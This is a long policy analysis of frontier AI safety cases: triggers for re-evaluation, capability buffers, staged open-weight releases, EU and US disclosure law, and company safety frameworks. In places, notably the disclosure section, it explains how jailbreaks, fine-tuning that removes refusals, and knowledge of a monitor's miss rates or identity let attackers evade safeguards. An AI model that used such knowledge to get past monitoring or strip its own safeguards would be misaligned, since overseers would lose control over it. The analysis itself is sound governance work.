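| Setting | New permissions | A user group gains access to relaxed safeguards or to systems outside the specification |
| Setting | Release of weights | Always |
| World | New jailbreak | Testers using it get harmful answers in less time than the safety case assumes |
| World | Stronger outside scaffold | The model's score with that scaffold exceeds the range the safety case covers |

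Most changes won't reach any of these triggers, but the developer should still log them and rerun the tests they could affect. The developer should also add up small changes, because five updates that each use 2% of pre-training compute together reach the 10% limit.

An increase in users can call for a new safety case because, in the formula used by Clymer and colleagues, risk rises in proportion to the number of attempts. If the estimated risk is half the permitted maximum, the developer can accept at most twice as many attempts, other things being equal.

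A developer that updates its model often can write the safety case about its update procedure, so that each update only has to pass the tests the procedure sets. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists requirements for governing such updates, including a registry of updates, a record of where the training data came from, a review of differences between versions, a safety test on a small trial deployment, and a way to return to the previous version. The update procedure then becomes part of the safety case's scope, and changing it would call for a new safety case.

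Companies that build on someone else's model can apply these triggers only if they hear about the changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of models across ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight of the nine providers they examined publish release notes, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. A customer should therefore ask for a fixed version of the model and for notice of changes to the filters around it.

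### Changes that affect more than the developer intended

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives five triggers for re-testing. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer should re-test the affected components after a material change in any of these:

- training data
- post-training methods
- model architecture
- tool use and agent capabilities
- release mode

The list rightly includes release mode, but it doesn't define "material". It also covers only changes that the developer makes, so a jailbreak or scaffold created by someone else would not trigger a re-test.

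It can also be hard to tell which components a change affects. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected. The score rose from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks.

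A developer that re-tested only the ability to find vulnerabilities would have seen a modest gain and missed the larger one. With a trigger based on architecture or parameter count, the developer would have missed both. After substantial post-training, it is safer to rerun every dangerous-capability test that the safety case cites, including tests for subjects the training didn't cover.

### Capability buffers

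The sample case allows for some of these changes by including a buffer, a margin for later gains that covers one year of better prompting and scaffolding plus some further training.

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, and the safety argument fails at 60. The developer expects better prompts and scaffolds to add 10 points a year, so a one-year buffer covers scores up to 50. Three months after release, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the score by 15 points, to 55. In the table, progress is assumed to return to 10 points a year after that.

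| Months after release | Forecast score | Actual score | Status of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Valid |
| 3 | 42.5 | 55 | Lapsed, because the score is above 50 |
| 9 | 47.5 | 60 | Lapsed, and the model has reached the limit |
| 12 | 50 | 62.5 | Lapsed, and the model is over the limit |

The safety case lapses at three months, when the model is still 5 points below the limit. The developer then has six months to write a new safety case, add safeguards or restrict access. If scores kept rising by 15 points a quarter, the developer would have only one month. A developer that tested once a year would discover the problem three months after the model reached the limit.

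Setting the buffer at the full 20 points would avoid early lapses, but the safety case would then lapse only when the model was already too dangerous. Measurement error also reduces the margin. If the test is accurate to within 5 points, a model that scores 55 could already be at 60.

The training part of the sample buffer needs tighter wording. Buhl and colleagues describe it as "additional training using over 10% of pre-training compute", which sets no upper limit. A usable version would cap the total at 10% of pre-training compute. Compute is still only a rough guide to capability, since a small amount of well-chosen training can add more than a large amount of training on ordinary text. The developer should also test the further-trained model with the new scaffold, because the gains from both count against the same 20 points.

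### Safety cases that follow monitored indicators

A buffer works only if someone keeps measuring. Buhl and colleagues want developers to monitor indicators relevant to a safety case's claims and to update the case at regular intervals, after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, or both.

A developer could attach a measurement and a limit to each claim in the safety case. If one claim is that staff read serious misuse reports within a day, software can check the delay every hour. When the delay passes the limit, the software marks that claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depends on it. A person then decides whether other evidence is sufficient or the service has to be restricted.

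OpenAI has put part of this into practice with Control Room and its plan to pause training runs when someone finds a flaw in their safety case. These arrangements connect a safety case to a working off switch, but people still have to judge whether the case's claims remain true.

Automatic updates suit some claims much better than others. A developer can count how many requests a filter blocks, but it can't directly count the harmful requests that the filter misses. An indicator also can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include. The indicators could easily all look fine when the safety argument no longer holds, so the developer should have people look for flaws in the argument as well as monitor the indicators.

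### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides before each step whether to continue. Casper and colleagues recommend this for open-weight models because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before the weights are public. Each step changes the setting, so it needs its own argument:

1. For vetted partners, the developer has to show that the partners are trustworthy and that their test environments are secure.
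2. For an API, it needs evidence about filters, monitoring, bans and the security of the weights.
3. For downloadable weights, it needs a worst-case evaluation of modified versions.

Evidence from one step applies only partly to the next. API traffic can show what people try to do with a model and how often, which helps estimate the number of attempts after the weights are public, but it doesn't show what people could do after removing the model's refusals.

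#### GLM-5.3

Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then broadened access and released an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

The steps were less distinct in the news coverage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes access for selected security partners in controlled environments. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model on the day it was announced. Unless the partners got access earlier, their findings could not have influenced the decision to admit subscribers.

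Z.AI also announced the two-week delay before the tests were over. A company can keep to such a schedule honestly, but a fixed date puts pressure on the people who might need to block the release. A better announcement would have stated which findings would stop the release. Two weeks is also too short to observe misuse that takes months to prepare.

Z.AI used the time before publication to harden the model as well as test it, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). If the hardening changed the weights, the partners tested an earlier checkpoint than the published one. The licence requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to undergo a security review by Z.AI, which gives Z.AI some influence over hosts.

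*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that people had been using a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter (a service that gives access to many companies' models) under the name Ox Alpha before Z.AI confirmed what it was. An anonymous trial with the public is still a deployment, so it needs a safety case before it begins.

#### Mistral Large 4

The French developer Mistral opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026), but they appeared on 29 October.

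*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the published model had three more weeks of training than the preview model, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral presents the extra training as a response to the preview, which is a reasonable use of a staged release. But two triggers for a new safety case then applied at once, a new checkpoint and the release of weights. Three weeks without a serious incident on the API would have been evidence about the old checkpoint behind Mistral's own controls, but the public received a new checkpoint without those controls.

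Skills in cyber defence can also help attackers. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards in response. In the company's own tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. This figure applies to the model as published, and a safety case for open weights would also need the refusal rate after attempts to train the refusals away. Selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, receive a specialised variant, which would need a separate safety case.

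A developer in Mistral's position could freeze the checkpoint before publishing the weights and run the worst-case evaluation on that exact file. If it then wanted to train the model further, it would postpone the release and repeat the evaluation.

### When a safety case lapses

If the safety case for a hosted model lapses, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, tighten the filters or stop access while it writes a new case. If other companies also host the model, these measures are only as effective as the developer's arrangements with them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. That was a routine retirement and not urgent, but a safety case should still state how quickly each host would have to stop serving the model in an emergency.

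A developer can't withdraw published weights when their safety case lapses. By 6 September, about nine days after the model's release, the *GLM-5.3* page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and linked to 37 versions with rounded weights and three fine-tuned ones. The download count includes repeat downloads, but there were clearly too many copies to track down.

If a developer later judges a published model too risky, Tse and colleagues recommend measures across the wider ecosystem. Download sites and hosting companies could check who their users are and watch for misuse, and the developer can warn the people who defend likely targets.

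The buffer for published weights therefore has to cover their whole useful life. In the worked example, the hosted model started at 40 and had a one-year buffer. If people will use the published weights for five years and scaffolds add 10 points a year, the model would have to start at 10 or below to stay within the limit of 60. It would have to start lower still to allow for fine-tuning or for a surprise like the scaffold that added 15 points. An expiry date on such a safety case is still useful, because hospitals, governments and other users can see from it when to stop relying on the argument.

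### Who is responsible for a derivative

When outsiders modify a model, the original developer may not know that a trigger has been reached, so some of the responsibility has to pass to whoever made the change. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of EU rules, a person or company whose modification significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its "provider" and takes on the legal duties of that role.

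The European Commission's guidelines add an indicative threshold based on compute. In the version published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the sample case, with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the further training that a 10% buffer would allow. A modifier could therefore exceed the buffer, making the original safety case lapse, without coming near the threshold.

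Removing safeguards usually takes far less compute than the threshold. Since the threshold is only indicative, a modification below it that has a large effect on risk might still make someone a provider, but a regulator would have to establish that effect. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model. For example, a company that built a much stronger scaffold around published weights might use no training compute.

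Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The problem is easier when the modifier cooperates. The original developer can publish its triggers, test scores and buffer size along with the weights. A company that fine-tunes the model or builds a new scaffold could then run the same tests, check whether its version is still within the buffer, and write its own safety case if it is not.

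## What do laws and published documents require, and who can check them?

A developer that publishes its triggers and buffer size along with its weights does so mostly by choice. Laws in the European Union and California make developers of frontier models disclose other things, some to the public and some only to regulators. None of these laws requires a safety case.

### The legal duties

The table covers three sets of rules and a voluntary code. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk.

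| Document | The model | Safeguards and setting | Who sees it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation (AI Act, Annex XI) | Architecture, parameter count, training methods, data sources and filtering, compute, energy use | Intended tasks, usage policy, method of distribution; with systemic risk, also test results, red-teaming and surrounding software | Regulators, on request | Yes |
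| EU Model Report (Code of Practice) | Architecture, capabilities, training, and differences between versions | Safeguards and their limits, intended behaviour, expected uses | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, for companies that sign |
| California transparency report (SB 53) | Release date, languages, types of output | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public, with redactions | Yes |
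| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | The public, with redactions | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Annex XI comes closest to the description of a model that Buhl and colleagues ask for, and it even requires the developer to give reasons for its main design choices. But under the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the only description of the model that the developer has to publish is a summary of its training content. Companies that build on the model receive separate documents about its capabilities and limitations.

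The AI Act exempts a developer from preparing the technical documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so most of the models a safety case would cover don't qualify.

The published parameter and token counts for DeepSeek's larger V4 model imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, just under the threshold. Later training counts too and could take the total over it. A regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to know whether it did, although the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

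#### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models, not the systems built from them, but it still calls for developers to consider the system architecture, other software the model may be part of, and the computing resources available when people use the model. A company that tested only the bare model would therefore not fully follow the Code.

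The Model Report also has to describe how the developer intends the model to behave. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, this includes the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. GovAI proposes that developers include the system prompt for each of their own products, such as the website, the mobile app and the API. The proposal makes sense because Anthropic's failure rate on harmful requests was about ten times higher through an API without a system prompt than on its website with one.

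The Code allows for the difference between hosted and open-weight models in two places. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them.

The Model Report is the document in the table most like a safety case. The developer has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, state its safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. These correspond to the objectives, buffer and triggers of a safety case. A developer with a good safety case could produce a Model Report with little extra work. Turning a Model Report into a safety case could take much more, because the report can describe tests and safeguards at length without showing which evidence supports which claim.

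Signing the Code is voluntary. The Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and Article 53 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the protection when it says that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta chose this route in 2025.

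The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes a two-year grace period for models that were already on the market, so some older models have until August 2027 to comply.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which have over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each must "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework that includes how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards and secures unreleased weights. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

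The law has no separate rules for releasing weights. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that offers an API. The report doesn't have to cover how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it.

SB 53 covers internal use more fully. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. If a company's staff use a model for months before its release, these summaries may be the only description of that setting that any outside body receives.

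A company could comply with SB 53 without arguing that a particular model is safe enough, because the required framework describes the company's approach and the transparency report summarises its assessments. The same will be true in New York, where the amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely.

California has also begun to address who checks these documents. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI backed both bills after reconsidering its position on some of the state's AI legislation because of the recent jump in capabilities. It also asked Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

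### What developers have promised

Before these laws, companies wrote their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and identifies nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, weight security and conditions for halting deployment. Eleven of the twelve policies cover weight security, which means protecting the weights from theft. None of the nine elements is a procedure for deciding whether to publish weights.

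Feakins and colleagues report that the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 defines their role most clearly. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, a safety case must pass internal review before the model's public launch. The company also plans such reviews for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR examined with one built around risk reports, which explain how the company assesses the dangers and why. Both companies' frameworks cover model weights mainly as something to protect from theft.

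OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides work similar to that of a safety case between two documents, though it doesn't use the term. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report explains how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release. The framework has no separate threshold for open-weight models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the ordinary "High" threshold to a version that its own staff had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

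Meta's 2025 framework also lacks a separate threshold for open weights. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level and it can't reduce the risk, and not to release a model at the "high" level. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in a newer framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

The companies also measure danger against different baselines, which affects how they would judge an open-weight release:

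- OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's comparable threshold uses a baseline without generative AI.
- Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

The first two baselines stay fixed, so a model counts as dangerous even if others can already do the same. Meta's baseline changes as other companies release models, so a similar model from another company could make Meta's own release acceptable. A moving baseline allows the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

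As an exception to its fixed baseline, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's open-weight release could easily meet this condition, since anyone can remove such a model's safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

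The framework by Tse and colleagues shows what a separate rule for weights could look like. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Decision on the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish, if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage access, for instance with an API or downloads for approved users |
| Red | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

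In the yellow zone, the developer can no longer publish by default and has to choose a form of access it can still control. None of the four companies' frameworks has an equivalent step.

### How much to disclose

Detailed disclosure lets outsiders check an argument instead of trusting it. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough for a reader to notice its conflicting statements about which snapshot the company tested. With a shorter card, the problem would still have existed, but readers could not have seen it.

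The same detail can help attackers and rivals. If a developer publishes its monitor's miss rate for each language, attackers learn which language to use. If it names the monitoring model and version, attackers could practise against that model before trying the real service. Rivals could learn from the data mix or the training methods, and a company that spent heavily on a filter may not want to share it with them.

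Some items in a specification are much more sensitive than others. Saying that a classifier screens all API traffic, or that an outside team spent 300 hours attacking it, helps reviewers and gives attackers little. The exact threshold at which the classifier blocks a request is much more useful to an attacker than to most readers. It is therefore hard to justify either refusing to discuss safeguards at all or demanding that developers publish everything.

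#### Redacted public versions

SB 53 lets a developer remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed, give its reasons as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers know what kind of information is missing. But the developer still decides what to remove, and it has an interest in removing anything that makes it look bad.

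#### Full versions for regulators

Companies that sign the EU Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Once the model is on the market, they must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and the assessment must record any failure to follow it. Confidentiality rules in the AI Act cover what the AI Office receives.

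This arrangement protects secrets well, but the public has to trust that the regulator has enough skilled staff to find a flaw and enough independence to act on it. The Code requires a public summary of the framework and Model Report only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a regulator could accept a weak argument without any outsider finding out.

#### Testers with deep access

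Outside testers can examine confidential material and publish their conclusions without disclosing it. The Code generally requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, but a company is exempt if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and internal states before release, while the developer can still reconsider.

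How much outside assessors can check depends on their terms of access. OpenAI's four outside assessors may see code and checkpoints, but critics say the assessors get too little contact with staff. A published assessment should therefore report what the assessors asked to see but did not get, and whether the company could edit the conclusions.

### What outsiders can verify

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can answer some questions without relying on the developer's word. The table assumes a skilled outsider who has the weights but not the training data or training code.

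| Item in the specification | Can the outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Size, architecture and precision | Yes, by inspecting the files |
| Identity of the checkpoint | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Capability and refusal scores | Yes, if the developer published the tests and settings |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Partly, because a successful attack refutes the claim but a failed one doesn't prove it |
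| Parent model | Partly, because methods for inferring it exist but a developer can defeat them |
| Training compute | No, beyond an estimate that uses the developer's own token count |
| Training data and filtering | No, beyond testing what the model seems to know |
| Safeguards on the developer's own API | No, because they are not in the download |
| Real use and monitoring | No, because people run their copies in private |

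Testing a model's knowledge can give stronger evidence that data filtering failed than that it worked, which matters for any safety argument that rests on filtered data. If a model explains a virology technique that the developer claims to have filtered out, the filter probably failed. If it can't, the filter may have worked, but the tester may also have asked badly, or the model may have learned the material and be unable to produce it until someone fine-tunes it.

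If a developer published its training data, an outsider could search it for hazardous text but couldn't tell from the weights whether the developer had trained on exactly that collection. Confirming this directly would require repeating the training, which takes about 10^25 FLOP for a model of DeepSeek V4's size. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. The EU requires developers to summarize the content they say they trained on, but the summary doesn't make their claim any easier to test.

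Some tools can recover a little of the lost monitoring. A developer can embed a fingerprint in the weights so that others can trace a derivative to its source, or a watermark that identifies text the model produces. Both are harder to preserve once people can alter the weights. Operators of download sites can see which derivatives people upload, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear at upload.

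A closed developer that gives auditors real access can be easier to check on training and monitoring than an open-weight developer, because the auditors can read the training logs and trace an alert from the classifier to the staff member who handled it. The model itself is easier to check when its weights are open, because anyone can repeat the tests without asking permission. This is a reason for a safety case about open weights to rest on claims that outsiders can retest, such as the result of a worst-case evaluation. An account of data filtering that outsiders can't verify should serve only as supporting evidence.

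### The critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) criticizes how researchers have built frontier AI safety cases. These researchers justify their approach by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that if the researchers leave out the methods those industries use, this justification fails and they should call their work something else.

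The main omission is the order of work. Feakins and colleagues say that safety management always starts with scoping the system and its context, followed by identifying what could go wrong, reducing those risks and documenting what remains. The AI papers tend to start with a dangerous capability, which the developer tests for in a finished model just before deploying it.

On this view, a specification would need more than a description of the finished model and its filters. The developer would also keep a hazard log from before training until it retires the model, listing each known hazard and what the company did about it. For each remaining risk, a named person or body would decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

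Their example is knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can't remove all of this knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer may have to accept that side effect. A specification written this way would show a reviewer why each safeguard is there and which hazard returns if someone removes it.

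Feakins and colleagues also want more attention to the organisation. One of the papers they criticise implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for systems with low capability. They suggest the opposite, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the people running it. Events at OpenAI in 2026 support their view, since employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach of Hugging Face.

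Some of the criticism seems too strong. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues already discuss steps throughout a system's life, though briefly. One early framework deliberately covered only deployment decisions and said developers could adapt it to training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines have since applied safety cases to training, which partly answers the complaint about focusing on deployment. But they still treat training as a separate stage, so they don't answer the objection to dividing the argument by stage.

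Their worked example is also less specific than their advice. Its main claim is that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", and its evidence comes from published research by many groups rather than from one system in one setting. It shows how to arrange an argument across development, deployment and later monitoring. A developer would still have to solve the harder problem of describing a model that people use for almost anything.

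Other critics would drop the safety case altogether. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose argument Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases worsen a company's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence and publishing reports on risk. His worry is plausible, because a team that has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and they blame the way people have used the method for AI.

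Greenblatt's risk reports would need a specification just as much, since a risk estimate also applies to a particular system in a particular setting. The dispute has more effect on who can check the result. Hazard logs, rejected designs and decisions to accept a risk are internal records, which publishing the weights does not reveal. The fuller description that Feakins and colleagues want would therefore depend heavily on auditors or regulators with access to these records.
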